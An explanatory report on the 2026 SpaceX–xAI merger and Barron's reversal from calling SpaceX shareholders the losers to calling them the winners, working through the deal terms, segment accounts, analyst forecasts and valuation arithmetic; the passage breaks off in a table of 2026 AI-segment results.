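# Barron's reversal on the SpaceX–xAI merger

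## What did SpaceX buy when it merged with xAI?

In February 2026 the rocket and satellite company SpaceX took over xAI, an artificial intelligence company. Elon Musk controlled both. Barron's wrote that month that SpaceX's shareholders might be the losers in the deal. In mid-September it ran a column headlined "Boy, we were wrong about SpaceX", which argued that the shareholders now looked like the winners because revenue from AI had grown faster than anyone expected.

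Barron's is an American financial weekly for investors, from the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*. Its columns present a journalist's argument at the time of writing, whereas an analyst's rating is a formal recommendation to buy, hold or sell that a bank or research firm supports with its own forecasts and keeps up to date.

### The two companies

Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 with the aim of one day colonizing Mars. It has since become a major partner of NASA and, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), by far the most successful commercial space company. Its main rocket is the Falcon 9, whose first stage lands after launch and flies again. Since 2023, SpaceX has launched more than 80% of the mass sent into orbit worldwide each year, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files with the American markets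 regulator before it first sells shares to the public.

Much of that cargo is satellites for Starlink, SpaceX's internet service. Starlink had about 9,600 satellites and 10.3 million subscribers at the end of March 2026, and it is the source of SpaceX's profit. The launch business lost money in 2025, largely because SpaceX spent $3.0 billion that year developing Starship, a much bigger rocket that was still in flight tests.

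xAI is far younger. It began work in March 2023 and makes Grok, a family of AI models and the chatbot of the same name. In March 2025 it absorbed X, the social network that Musk had bought in October 2022, when it was still Twitter. That deal too was an exchange of shares, so former Twitter shareholders who had stayed in ended up, two exchanges later, with stock in a rocket company. (SpaceX has since renamed xAI SpaceXAI, and in October 2026 announced a further change to SpaceXSI.)

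About 520 million people a month used X or Grok at the end of 2025, though only 89 million of them used Grok's AI features. The other large asset was the two data centre complexes xAI had built, Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, and Colossus II in Memphis and nearby Southaven, Mississippi. Together they had about one gigawatt of computing power by June 2026, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. xAI got the first part of Colossus running in 122 days, inside an old factory building.

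xAI had also run up billions of dollars in debt, and regulators were looking into its chatbot's spread of sexualized images. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described these problems alongside SpaceX's government contracts and lack of credible competitors. Its headline suggests one possible motive for the merger, which is rescuing xAI from its debt.

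### The terms

SpaceX announced the purchase on Monday 2 February, ahead of its initial public offering (IPO), or first sale of shares to the public, which Fortune (2026) expected to be massive. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to people familiar with it cited in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). That made it the largest merger on record, ahead of Vodafone's $203 billion purchase of Mannesmann in 2000, according to GDN Online's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record setting deal*.

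Both companies were private, so no stock market had set either value. The most recent prices came from deals with small groups of investors, which valued SpaceX at $800 billion in a sale of insiders' shares and xAI at $230 billion in November 2025. The merger valued SpaceX 25% higher and xAI about 9% higher. This slightly favored SpaceX's owners, because xAI's owners had a claim to 20% of the combined company instead of the 22% they would have had at the earlier prices.

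SpaceX exchanged 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share. Some xAI staff could instead take $75.46 in cash per share, the same price investors had agreed to pay in xAI's latest funding round, in December 2025. The deal therefore valued one SpaceX share at about $527 ($75.46 divided by 0.1433). SpaceX split each of its shares into five on 4 May 2026, so the comparable price after the split is about $105.

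SpaceX paid for xAI almost entirely in its own shares, and most accounts call the deal an all-stock merger. SpaceX issued 443 million shares (2.2 billion after the split) and paid $2.9 billion in cash, a little over 1% of the price.

### What happens to the existing owners

A buyer that pays in new shares spends no cash, but its existing owners each end up with a smaller part of a larger company. Those who held SpaceX shares before the merger went from owning all of SpaceX to owning about 80% of SpaceX and xAI together. Later share counts are consistent with this, since the new shares make up just under a fifth of those outstanding on 1 May 2026, excluding 1.3 billion restricted shares that Musk can vote but has not yet earned.

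Suppose a fund owned 1% of SpaceX before the deal, a stake worth $10 billion at the deal's valuation. Afterwards it owns 0.8% of the combined company. If xAI was worth $250 billion, the combined company is worth $1.25 trillion and the fund's stake is still worth $10 billion. If xAI was worth only $100 billion, the stake is worth $8.8 billion. If xAI was worth $500 billion, the stake is worth $12 billion.

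In general, with S for the true value of SpaceX alone and X for that of xAI, the original shareholders come out ahead when 0.8 × (S + X) is greater than S, that is, when X is more than a quarter of S. So it isn't enough to ask whether xAI was worth $250 billion. If SpaceX by itself was really worth $1.5 trillion, its owners paid in underpriced shares, and xAI had to be worth $375 billion for them to break even. (All of this leaves aside any value that the two businesses create only by being together.)

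Unlike the fund, Musk was a large owner of both companies. If a bad exchange ratio hurt him as a SpaceX shareholder, he recovered at least part of the loss as an xAI shareholder. An investor who held only SpaceX had no xAI gain to offset the loss.

### Who approved it

The two companies signed on Saturday 31 January and set the closing for the following Monday. According to SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), xAI's sole director declared the terms fair to xAI's stockholders. SpaceX's directors unanimously declared them fair to SpaceX's stockholders and resolved to recommend that those stockholders approve.

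Musk chaired the SpaceX board and had been a director of xAI. Another SpaceX director, Antonio Gracias, runs Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm that had been leasing computing equipment to an xAI subsidiary since October 2025. Valor's leases with xAI, including two from 2026, now total about $20 billion in payments over their terms.

The D&O Diary (2026), a blog on the legal liability of company directors, compared the deal with a merger of two public companies under one person's control. That would ordinarily have called for a committee of independent directors, outside advisers, an expert opinion that the price was fair, a shareholder vote and full disclosure of the board's deliberations. The blog concluded that because both companies were private, Musk could in effect set the relative valuations, close the deal and tell investors afterwards. In its view, this only postponed the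 scrutiny until the IPO. The original shareholders were therefore bound by a ratio of four to one that no independent process had tested.

### The official reason

In his memo on the merger, Musk argued that AI depends on data centers on the ground, which need "immense amounts of power and cooling", Scientific American reported. The combined company plans to put AI computers on as many as a million satellites, power them with near-constant sunlight and link them to the ground through Starlink. SpaceX expects to begin deploying them as early as 2028.

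### The accounts for 2025

Musk held a majority of the votes in SpaceX, xAI and X, so accounting rules treat the merger as a reorganization of businesses under common control rather than an ordinary purchase. This affects every figure that follows in two ways.

SpaceX restated its past accounts as if the three businesses had already been together. The $18.7 billion in revenue for 2025 therefore covers all three, although the combined company did not exist until February 2026.

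The other effect is that the $250 billion price appears nowhere on SpaceX's balance sheet, where the merged company's assets totaled only $102 billion at the end of March 2026. An ordinary buyer records what it paid, books the excess over the identifiable assets as "goodwill", and must write the goodwill down if the business disappoints. SpaceX instead carried xAI over at its old book values and recorded no new goodwill, so even if it overpaid, no write-down of goodwill from the merger will reveal it.

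SpaceX reports three segments. The AI segment includes xAI, X and the data centers, and since August 2026 it has also included Cursor, an AI coding tool. SpaceX has called the segment "Super Intelligence" since the third quarter of 2026.

| 2025, in $ billion | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Adjusted Ebitda | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space (launches, Starship) | 4.1 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 3.8 |
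| Connectivity (Starlink) | 11.4 | 4.4 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| AI (xAI, X, data centers) | 3.2 | −6.4 | −1.2 | 12.7 |
| Whole company | 18.7 | −2.6 | 6.6 | 20.7 |

SpaceX made an operating loss of $2.6 billion, but without the AI segment it would have made an operating profit of $3.8 billion on revenue of $15.5 billion. The AI segment brought in 17% of the company's revenue and accounted for 61% of its capital spending, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centers, chips, rockets and satellites.

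Most of the segment's revenue did not come from AI in the usual sense, since advertising, Twitter's old business, supplied $1.8 billion of the $3.2 billion. The other $1.4 billion came from all other sources, including Grok subscriptions and data licensing. Compute rental, in which other companies pay to use SpaceX's data centers, became large only in May 2026, when SpaceX signed agreements with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The segment's revenue had grown by 22% since 2024, while its operating loss had roughly quadrupled from $1.6 billion.

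Ebitda, or earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization, leaves out the gradual wearing out of equipment, which is a large cost for anyone who owns data centers full of expensive chips. The AI segment lost $1.2 billion by SpaceX's "adjusted" version of Ebitda and $6.4 billion by the ordinary operating measure. Both figures are accurate, so two writers can describe the same business quite differently depending on which column they use. The gap consists of $3.6 billion in depreciation and amortization, plus $1.1 billion in pay that staff received as shares and $0.5 billion in restructuring costs, which the adjusted version also leaves out.

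Free cash flow avoids that problem. It is cash from operations minus capital spending, and when it is negative, the company is using up its cash or must raise more. In 2025 the combined businesses generated $6.8 billion in cash from operations and had $20.7 billion in capital spending, so their free cash flow was about −$14 billion. They covered the gap by selling $18.8 billion of new stock and borrowing $16.1 billion.

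SpaceX's shareholders also took on the risk of xAI's debts. xAI continued as a wholly owned subsidiary, which keeps its debts, contracts and legal liabilities separate from SpaceX's, as NDTV reported at the time. But in March 2026 SpaceX itself took out a $20 billion bank loan and used it to pay off the loans of X and xAI for $18.9 billion, including a $1.2 billion penalty for early repayment. One of the old xAI debts had carried 12.5% interest, while the new loan costs at most 1.75 percentage points above a benchmark rate. The refinancing was probably sensible, since a stronger borrower pays less interest. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries also guarantees the Valor leases.

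### Timeline

All dates are in 2026.

- **2 February:** SpaceX completes the merger with xAI. Later in the month Barron's writes that SpaceX's shareholders may be the losers.
- **12 June:** SpaceX goes public at $135 a share, against the split-adjusted $105 or so of the merger.
- **4 August:** It publishes its first quarterly results as a public company. Investors compare such results with the consensus estimate, the average forecast of the analysts who follow a company.
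- **14 August:** It closes the purchase of Cursor. The two companies had signed the merger agreement on 16 June, according to SpaceX's *Current Report on Form 8-K* (2026).
- **Mid-September:** Barron's publishes "Boy, we were wrong about SpaceX".
- **20 October:** SpaceX publishes its third-quarter results, about five weeks after the column, so they can test the new view but did not prompt it.

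## Why did Barron's first say SpaceX shareholders had lost?

On 5 February 2026, three days after the merger, Al Root wrote in Barron's that SpaceX's shareholders "might be the losers" in the deal. Root thought the big winners were former Twitter shareholders.

Root described SpaceX as "a cash machine" whose Ebitda was perhaps as high as 50% of its revenue and might reach $10 billion in 2026. xAI had little revenue and was using up cash in a crowded market, so it needed the merger more than SpaceX did. SpaceX's shareholders had owned a profitable business with few serious rivals, and now they owned a riskier one that would have to pay for xAI's growth.

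### Was SpaceX a cash machine?

The phrase and the estimates of SpaceX's profits both came from Greg Martin, a managing director at Rainmaker Securities, which runs a market in the shares of private companies. Readers couldn't check the estimates because SpaceX had not yet published any accounts. Root used the losses of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for xAI's side of the comparison. Those losses were reasonable evidence that building AI models is expensive, but they couldn't show how much xAI was losing.

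Barron's later noted that its articles often relay the opinions of investors and analysts rather than its own, but it did not disown the February article on those grounds. Its September column, reprinted in Mint as *Boy, we were wrong about SpaceX*, treats the verdict as the magazine's own and says it called SpaceX "the big loser", with no "might", so the reversal looks sharper in the retelling than it was.

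Martin's estimates have held up well. Starlink and the space business together had adjusted Ebitda of $7.9 billion in 2025, or 51% of their revenue. Reaching $10 billion in 2026 would take growth of about 27%. That was realistic, since Starlink's Ebitda had risen from $3.8 billion to $7.2 billion in one year, according to the IPO figures in ABC Money's *SpaceX IPO Valuation Races Toward $3trn After Blockbuster Debut* (2026).

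The description "cash machine" is harder to defend once capital spending is counted. In 2025, Starlink's Ebitda exceeded its capital spending by $3.0 billion, but capital spending at the space business, which was developing Starship, exceeded that business's Ebitda by $3.1 billion. Together, the two businesses had nothing left after capital spending, even before interest and taxes.

This strengthens Root's worry. If SpaceX really had billions to spare each year, it could have paid for much of xAI's expansion itself. Instead, most of the money had to come from loans or from selling new shares, and new shares would shrink existing shareholders' stakes again.

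### How badly did xAI need the money?

Reports in the first week of February left little doubt that xAI was spending heavily. Mediafax's *xAI se unește cu SpaceX pentru bani* cited figures shown to investors, according to which xAI spent about $9.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The Week's *Elon Musk's starry mega-merger* cited a rate of $1 billion a month, with $12 billion of debt remaining from the purchase of Twitter. Bloomberg Government reported that much of xAI's revenue came from Musk's other businesses, so even that small revenue was weak evidence of outside demand.

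Accounts that SpaceX later published support this. The AI segment's negative Ebitda and capital spending add up to about $14 billion for 2025, or nearly $1.2 billion a month.

On the other hand, xAI had just raised $20 billion. At the 2025 rate of spending, that would have lasted almost a year and a half, so xAI was not about to run out of money. But its spending was accelerating. Capital spending on AI reached $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and at that rate $20 billion would last less than eight months. Some of the increase may have happened only because xAI now had SpaceX behind it. Tim Farrar, a satellite industry analyst quoted by Mediafax, thought that xAI needed money right away and that orbital data centers were a distant goal.

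Outsiders could still only estimate the combined company's profits a month later. Fortune (2026) pieced together the available figures in March and correctly concluded that the company probably had zero or negative earnings after depreciation and interest.

### Does a weak partner mean a bad deal?

Root's facts were mostly right, but they don't show that SpaceX's shareholders lost. A company can be short of cash and still be worth buying if the price is low enough.

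The party that needs a deal more usually has to accept worse terms, and xAI's owners accepted an exchange ratio that slightly favored SpaceX's owners. But judging by the 2025 accounts, the discount appears to have been too small. At the merger's prices, SpaceX without AI was worth about 65 times its revenue and the AI segment about 78 times. SpaceX's owners were paying more per dollar of revenue for a business that lost money and was growing more slowly than Starlink. The critic Gary Marcus, in *Four theories about the SpaceX*, also thought that Musk had overpaid for xAI, his own company.

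Past revenue is a poor guide to a young AI company, though, and Brett Winton of the investment firm Ark had already made the opposite case publicly. He argued that SpaceX was going to bet on computing power staying scarce whether or not it bought xAI, as Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Tie-Up Could Give xAI A Massive Compute Edge* reported on 3 February. He thought buying xAI gave SpaceX's shareholders a claim on the very large profits that might follow. Root's point about risk is compatible with this, because a riskier company has a wider range of outcomes, including some better than anything a rocket and satellite business could have produced.

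Based on what outsiders could know in February, it was fair to say that xAI needed SpaceX more than the reverse, and SpaceX's shareholders had clearly taken on more risk. The claim that they had lost money on the merger was a guess about xAI's future, so Root was right to write "might."

### Did Twitter's old shareholders double their money?

Musk and a group of co-investors paid $44 billion for Twitter in 2022, and some later wrote down their stakes by about 80%. After the sales to xAI and then to SpaceX, Root estimated that the former Twitter shareholders had more than doubled their money.

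The headline prices include debt, so they don't show how much the owners gained or lost. About $13 billion of the $44 billion was borrowed, so the owners had put in roughly $31 billion. In March 2025 the price was $45 billion including debt, according to the trade publication IFR, and the owners received xAI stock worth $33 billion. *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (Gerut, 2026) also gives the $33 billion figure. The owners had roughly their money back, but Musk had set the price on both sides of the deal.

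X's owners had a claim to only part of the $250 billion that SpaceX paid for xAI. In the March 2025 deal, Musk valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion, so X's owners received about 29% of a combined company worth $113 billion. If they had kept that whole share, it would have been worth $73 billion in the SpaceX merger, or 2.2 times X's value in the 2025 deal.

But xAI issued new shares in the meantime. The $20 billion funding round alone would have given new investors about a twelfth of the company, if all of it bought new shares. That cuts the $73 billion to about $67 billion, which is almost exactly double the March 2025 value and slightly more than double the money invested in 2022. Earlier funding rounds and shares for staff would lower the figure further, so "roughly doubled" is safer than "more than doubled".

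A $100 investment in Twitter in 2022 was worth about $20 on paper at its lowest, a little over $100 in March 2025 and about $215 after the SpaceX merger. Very little of that recovery came from SpaceX. The merger valued xAI only about 9% above its previous funding round, and the rest of the gain came from outside investors paying more for xAI during 2025. The recovery is therefore weak evidence of a loss to SpaceX's shareholders. The merger did give Twitter's old shareholders stock in a much stronger company shortly before it went public.

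### Did Barron's warn about the financial structure?

Russian summaries of the September column describe the February warning differently. *Как же мы ошибались насчет SpaceX* (2026) describes a concern that SpaceX would have to finance an AI business, which matches Root's article. МирТесен's *Barron's обновил прогнозы* adds a concern that the merger would complicate SpaceX's financial structure. Root did not argue this on 5 February, and no other Barron's article from that month seems to.

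The Economist did say something close to it. According to Vedomosti's *The Economist назвал скрытый смысл объединения SpaceX и xAI Маска* (2026), the magazine thought the merger would further complicate the agreements around Musk's companies. For instance, Google owned 7% of SpaceX and would now own part of xAI, a competitor. The summary may mix up the two publications, or it may just be a loose paraphrase.

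One xAI investor told IFR to expect a simpler debt structure. The proceeds of an IPO could pay off some of xAI's loans and bonds and lower the company's interest rates. IFR thought the biggest danger was that Musk would destroy value in SpaceX by loading it with the cost of AI, which is much closer to Root's complaint.

### Where did $90 a share come from?

By June, investors had moved from asking who got the better of the merger to deciding whether to buy SpaceX stock in the IPO at $135. On 5 June, Root (2026) advised readers in *Elon Musk's $1.8 Trillion SpaceX IPO Is Too Big to Succeed* to wait for "something closer to $90 a share".

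Root cited two outside valuations of SpaceX and concluded that a fair value for the whole company was probably nearer $1 trillion than $2 trillion. The research firm Morningstar had valued it at $780 billion, and Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, at about $1.3 trillion, or $99 a share. Root's own figure of $90 a share was not calculated from a forecast of SpaceX's profits. It works out at $1.2 trillion, using the number of shares implied by the IPO price.

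Morningstar estimated that SpaceX was worth $63 a share. Its *Why We Think the SpaceX IPO Is Overvalued* gave a 7% chance to the best scenario it considered, in which Starship would be reusable and large data centers in orbit would succeed. Morningstar estimated that the stock would be worth $154 in that case, so even if Musk's most ambitious plans worked, buyers would gain only 14% on the IPO price.

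Root's own argument was mainly about size. At $1.8 trillion, SpaceX would cost 40 times its expected 2026 sales and 175 times its expected Ebitda. Google was worth about $23 billion when it went public in 2004, and its stock had since gained 17,000%. To match that gain, SpaceX would have to be worth $300 trillion. Tesla, too, had found it harder to produce large returns as it grew, and its stock had barely moved since the end of 2024. This is a good argument against expecting another Google, but a stock can be a sensible purchase with a much smaller return.

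Root was more positive about SpaceX's businesses than about its stock. He called the company "a spectacular success" and noted that Starlink's Ebitda margin was over 60%, compared with 38% for big American telecom companies. The AI business was still doing badly, with an operating loss of $2.5 billion in the first quarter alone. But Root now expected compute rental to reduce those losses. Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month and Google $920 million, and Root thought other customers might follow.

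Those two contracts come to about $26 billion a year at their full rates, eight times the AI segment's 2025 revenue. The article that recommended $90 therefore already included the source of the growth that changed Barron's mind in September. Root treated the contracts as a way to limit losses, which was understandable because Google had not yet begun to pay the full fee and could still cancel if SpaceX failed to deliver enough chips by the end of September.

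The $90 valuation also says less about the merger than it might seem to. It was about 14% below the split-adjusted price of $105 at which SpaceX had issued shares for xAI, so it implied that the February prices were too high overall. It did not imply that SpaceX's owners had made a bad exchange, since both companies could have been overpriced. Morningstar's $780 billion included $170 billion for AI, which leaves $610 billion for everything else. An 80% share of the total is $624 billion, so on those figures the original shareholders came out slightly ahead. (Morningstar made its estimate after SpaceX had signed the Anthropic contract, which nobody could have counted on in February.)

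Investors who took the advice to wait missed an early rise in the stock. It closed at around $160 on its first day of trading and reached $192 on the next, ABC Money reported, more than twice what Root had suggested paying. But two days of trading are weak evidence of a company's worth, and Root had expected Musk's many fans among small investors to buy heavily regardless of the price. Analysts' forecasts also gave Barron's little reason to drop its caution that summer. In July, analysts still expected SpaceX to use up $24 billion of cash in 2030.

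## What did Barron's take back, and when?

In a mid-September column, Root withdrew the judgments that SpaceX had been the big loser in the merger with xAI and that its stock was worth $90 a share. Barron's now thought that SpaceX's shareholders looked like the winners and that the stock was worth "far more than $90".

In June, Barron's had advised readers to wait for a price of $90. The column now treated that price as too low but did not give a new one. It said that Barron's "isn't calling SpaceX stock a buy yet", because nobody could say exactly how AI revenue would turn out.

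Barron's had published the column by Monday 14 September, when *Как же мы ошибались насчет SpaceX* ("How wrong we were about SpaceX") appeared on the Russian technology site iXBT. The Indian newspaper Mint had reprinted the full text by the next day. By then, SpaceX had published only one set of quarterly results as a public company, those of 4 August.

### Did the column credit the integration of xAI?

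A reader of *Как же мы ошибались насчет SpaceX* could get the impression that it did, because the article mentions xAI's integration into SpaceX in the same sentence as the revenue growth. The column itself doesn't mention integration. Its explanation is that AI revenue "simply accelerated faster than anyone expected".

If integration had caused the growth, the merger would deserve the credit, and xAI would have grown more slowly on its own. Root's argument doesn't need that to be true. The original SpaceX shareholders got about 80% of the combined company, so they gain when xAI becomes more valuable, even if rockets and satellites had nothing to do with it. Most of the growth came from compute rental, in data centers on the ground, and xAI had been building those since long before the merger. (SpaceX's money may well have sped up the later construction, but the column doesn't argue that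 either.)

### How much did the forecasts change?

The column's main evidence is that analysts had raised their forecasts. These are the consensus estimates it compares:

| Consensus estimate | Earlier figure | Date of earlier figure | Mid-September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales in 2027 | $70 billion | around the June IPO | $100 billion |
| Ebitda in 2027 | $28 billion | around the June IPO | $59 billion |
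| AI revenue in 2027 | $38 billion | July | $60 billion |
| Free cash flow in 2030 | −$24 billion | July | positive |
| AI revenue in 2031 | about $150 billion | "earliest estimates" | $530 billion |

The column gives no amount for the positive cash flow in 2030 and no date for the earliest estimates of 2031 revenue. The July dates are plausible because Fortune's *SpaceX stock falls back to earth shortly after Wall Street analysts* (2026) came out on 18 July.

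It's hard to say exactly how much of the improvement came from AI because the starting dates differ. The forecast for AI revenue in 2027 rose by $22 billion after July, while the forecast for total sales rose by $30 billion after the June IPO. AI accounts for nearly three quarters of the increase if analysts expected the same AI revenue in June as in July, and for more if they expected less in June. Either way, Root was right that most of the improvement came from AI.

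The Ebitda estimate is odder because it rose by $31 billion, slightly more than the sales estimate did. The extra sales can't explain all of that, because even a full data center has to pay for electricity and staff. Analysts must also have raised the profit margins they forecast on the sales they already expected, and the overall Ebitda margin rose from 40% to 59%. Forecasts of profit after depreciation probably improved much less, since buying the computers is the biggest cost of a business that rents them out.

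Patra and Kapadia (2026), in *SpaceX postQ*, found that separate consensus figures from S&P Global, a financial data company, moved in the same direction. In the days after the August results, analysts raised their forecast for SpaceX's 2026 revenue by 14%, to $45.9 billion, and their forecast for AI revenue by 25%. They also went from expecting a $1.5 billion loss for the year to expecting a $3.1 billion profit.

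But analysts also raised their forecast for capital spending on AI in 2026 by 39%, which the column leaves out. For the third quarter, they raised expected AI revenue by less than 5% and expected AI capital spending by 55%. Root wrote that faster growth had reduced the cash SpaceX was expected to use up. That was true of the forecasts for 2030, but SpaceX could still use up more cash before then, and shareholders might have to put up more money or accept a smaller share of the company.

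"Faster than anyone expected" is also a little too strong. It was faster than the average analyst expected. SpaceX itself was targeting $100 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and it repeated that target in August. If it hit the target in December and then stopped growing, its 2027 sales would be $100 billion, which is what analysts were forecasting in September. So even after all the revisions, analysts either doubted the target or expected almost no growth after it.

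The forecast for 2031 deserves the least trust. SpaceX's AI revenue would have to grow by 72% a year to go from $60 billion in 2027 to $530 billion in 2031. That may happen, but the estimate had more than tripled since analysts first made it, which suggests they had very little to base it on.

### How much is AI revenue worth per share?

Root's $90 had relied partly on Damodaran's valuation, so the column went back to it and asked what would happen with more AI revenue. (It didn't return to Morningstar's much lower valuation, the other one Root had cited in June.)

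Damodaran values SpaceX by forecasting the cash each of its businesses will produce. For each business, he estimates revenue in 2036 and the share that will be operating profit, then subtracts the investment needed to reach that size. Finally, he discounts the cash, because money in the future is worth less than money now. At the 8.37% annual rate he used in June, a dollar in 2036 is worth about 45 cents today.

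Damodaran (2026), in *To a Trillion(s) Dollars and beyond*, first did this in April, before SpaceX had published its accounts, and arrived at $1.22 trillion. He assumed that xAI would mostly sell subscriptions to consumers and have $80 billion of revenue in 2036. He acknowledged how uncertain this was, especially for AI, a market he thought could be worth tens of billions of dollars or trillions.

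He revised the valuation in early June, in *Revisiting the SpaceX Valuation* (2026), after reading SpaceX's prospectus. The planned purchase of Cursor suggested that xAI wanted business customers too, so he doubled his forecast of its 2036 revenue to $160 billion. He also cut its forecast operating margin to 25%, because competition was strong and AI services were expensive to deliver. His estimate of the businesses' value hardly changed. Adding the $75 billion SpaceX expected to raise in the IPO brought the total to about $1.3 trillion, or about $100 a share.

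Root thought $160 billion now looked "way too low". The column put the stock at about $140 with $500 billion of AI revenue in 2036, and at about $200 with $1 trillion. Root concluded that every $100 billion of AI revenue in 2036 is worth about $10 a share today.

The column's own figures imply closer to $12 a share than $10 for each $100 billion of AI revenue. Going from $160 billion to $500 billion adds $40 a share, or $11.80 per $100 billion. Going from $500 billion to $1 trillion adds $60, or $12 per $100 billion. At $10, a trillion dollars of AI revenue would make the stock worth $184 instead of $200. Root was probably rounding, and the difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the revenue.

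Root chose $500 billion for 2036 because it was close to what analysts expected for 2031. If the analysts are right, the figure is cautious, since it allows for no growth between 2031 and 2036. Reaching $1 trillion would take growth of about 14% a year over those five years. But $500 billion is ambitious compared with Damodaran's estimate of $160 billion. He put the whole market for AI products and services for businesses at $3 trillion to $4 trillion, so his estimate was a market share of 4% to 5%. On the same basis, $500 billion would be 13% to 17%, and $1 trillion would be at least a quarter. The comparison is rough because compute rental may not belong in that market.

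### What has to stay the same?

The value per $100 billion of revenue barely changes as revenue grows. That makes sense only if the extra revenue earns about the same margin as the first $160 billion and needs about as much investment per dollar. The calculation also seems to keep Damodaran's discount rate, number of shares, and forecasts for rockets and Starlink. Root acknowledged that it rests on "many tacit assumptions", including guesses about profit margins and the growth of SpaceX's other businesses.

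The margin matters most. Between April and June, Damodaran doubled his forecast of AI revenue for 2036, but his forecast of operating profit rose little or not at all because he lowered the margin. In April he expected revenue of $80 billion and a margin of 50%, which gives a profit of $40 billion. In June he expected $160 billion and 25%, which gives the same profit. His June post puts the earlier margin at 45%, which would make the April profit $36 billion.

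He also raised the margin for launches from 40% to 45%, assumed slower growth in the next few years and more investment, and used a higher discount rate. He explained in the slides for the June valuation, *Separating the wheat from the chaff in financial statements!* (2026), that the good and bad news in the prospectus had roughly offset each other.

The same thing could happen to Root's $140. If SpaceX had $500 billion of AI revenue in 2036 but kept only 8% of it as operating profit, the AI business would again earn $40 billion. SpaceX would also have spent far more on data centers to get there, so the stock would be worth less than $100. But if computing power stayed scarce and margins ended up above 25%, $140 would be too low. An investor can't determine which of these to expect from a revenue forecast alone.

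Damodaran told Barron's that he wasn't ready to change his numbers, because most of the growth came from compute rental rather than xAI's own products. The $140 and $200 figures therefore come from applying his method to someone else's revenue forecasts, and aren't his opinion of what the stock is worth.

### What does this imply about the merger?

The column concludes from higher AI revenue that the original shareholders look like winners, but it never calculates whether they gained from the merger. Its figures for the stock allow a rough estimate.

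At $12 a share for every $100 billion of AI revenue, the $160 billion in Damodaran's June valuation is worth about $19 a share, which leaves about $81 for the rest of SpaceX. The original shareholders break even if AI is worth a quarter as much as the rest, or about $20 a share, so on the June figures they came out very slightly behind. With $500 billion of AI revenue, AI would be worth about $59 a share and they would be far ahead.

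This is crude, because it ignores the money SpaceX put into AI after the merger and carries over every assumption about margins. Still, it supports Root's reasoning. When Root wrote about the stock in June, the merger looked close to a fair exchange under a well-known outside valuation. A modest improvement in the outlook for AI would be enough to turn that into a gain.

### Why wasn't the stock a buy?

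According to the column, SpaceX traded at a value of about 34 times its expected Ebitda for 2027. Analysts expected Ebitda of $59 billion, so SpaceX was worth about $2 trillion at the time. *SpaceX profit beats estimates on 161% revenue jump*, The Business Times' article on the October results, gives a similar market value and a closing price of $147.79. The stock was therefore probably trading at around $150 when the column came out.

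At the June estimate of $28 billion, the same $2 trillion valuation would have been about 72 times Ebitda. The multiple had halved because analysts had raised their profit forecasts. Root took the lower multiple as a sign that the valuation wasn't "all that astronomical anymore".

Root compared SpaceX with GE Aerospace, which makes jet engines, and GE Vernova, which makes power-plant equipment. Both traded at about 25 times Ebitda, while the S&P 500 traded at about 13 times. At 25 times Ebitda, SpaceX would be worth just under $1.5 trillion, or roughly $110 a share. SpaceX might deserve a higher multiple because it is growing faster, but it also has to keep paying for chips and data centers, and Ebitda doesn't include that spending.

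In April, Damodaran predicted this kind of argument. He expected that optimistic analysts would be unable to justify SpaceX's price with past results and would turn to forecasts for later years. He had no objection in principle, as long as they treated comparable companies the same way, but he showed how much the choice of year matters. At a value of $1.25 trillion, SpaceX was priced at about 80 times its 2025 revenue but only about 4 times the revenue he expected in 2035.

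He was equally unimpressed by the opposite argument. In June he called it "lazy and unconvincing" to reject SpaceX just because it lost money or traded at a high multiple of revenue. Those points were a large part of Root's case at the time. He thought investors should argue instead about the size of SpaceX's markets and its future margins. By that standard, the September column's discussion of AI revenue improves on the June article, but the comparison with GE doesn't help much.

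A price of around $150 is also a better reason for caution than any the column gives, because it was higher than the $140 that Root calculated from $500 billion of AI revenue. On the column's figures, SpaceX would need about $580 billion of AI revenue in 2036 for $150 to be a fair price, more than three times what Damodaran had forecast in June. Someone who bought at that price would need the analysts' new optimism to be right just to get a normal return.

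### How good was the evidence?

The column's numbers are forecasts, valuations that depend on forecasts, and multiples of forecasts. It gives no reported figure for SpaceX's revenue or profit. The actual results behind its numbers came from one strong quarter, in which AI revenue was 27% above the consensus estimate, according to Patra and Kapadia.

Barron's February verdict was also a guess, and a better-informed guess is a good reason to reverse it. Forecasts also matter more for SpaceX than for most companies, because so much of its price depends on profits it hasn't made yet.

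But the five estimates in the table are not independent. The same analysts made them, based on the same quarter, the same few large contracts and the same targets from SpaceX. If one big customer left, all five would probably get worse. The evidence was strong enough to justify abandoning $90, but it was weaker support for naming the winners of a seven-month-old merger.

The September forecasts soon looked too low. Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* (2026) reported that in October SpaceX told investors to expect revenue of $33 billion to $37 billion in the first quarter of 2027. That is about a third of what analysts had expected for the whole year when Barron's changed its mind.

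## What did SpaceX's results show about the AI business and its costs?

The AI segment had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, $2.56 billion in the second and $7.56 billion in the third. Analysts had raised their forecasts sharply after the August results, but third-quarter revenue still exceeded the $6.47 billion they expected (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). The first results after the Barron's column supported its view that AI revenue was growing unusually fast.

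The growth was also sudden. The segment's revenue had been $813 million in the third quarter of 2025, almost the same as in the first quarter of 2026. Even someone who had seen xAI's books in February would have found little sign of the coming growth in its sales figures.

In August, SpaceX (2026) published detailed accounts for the first two quarters. The table adds the main figures from its October results. The Ebitda estimate comes from Teslarati's *SpaceX delivers blockbuster Q3 results as Super Intelligence segment booms* (2026).

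| AI segment in 2026, in $ billion | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.8 | 2.6 | 7.6 |
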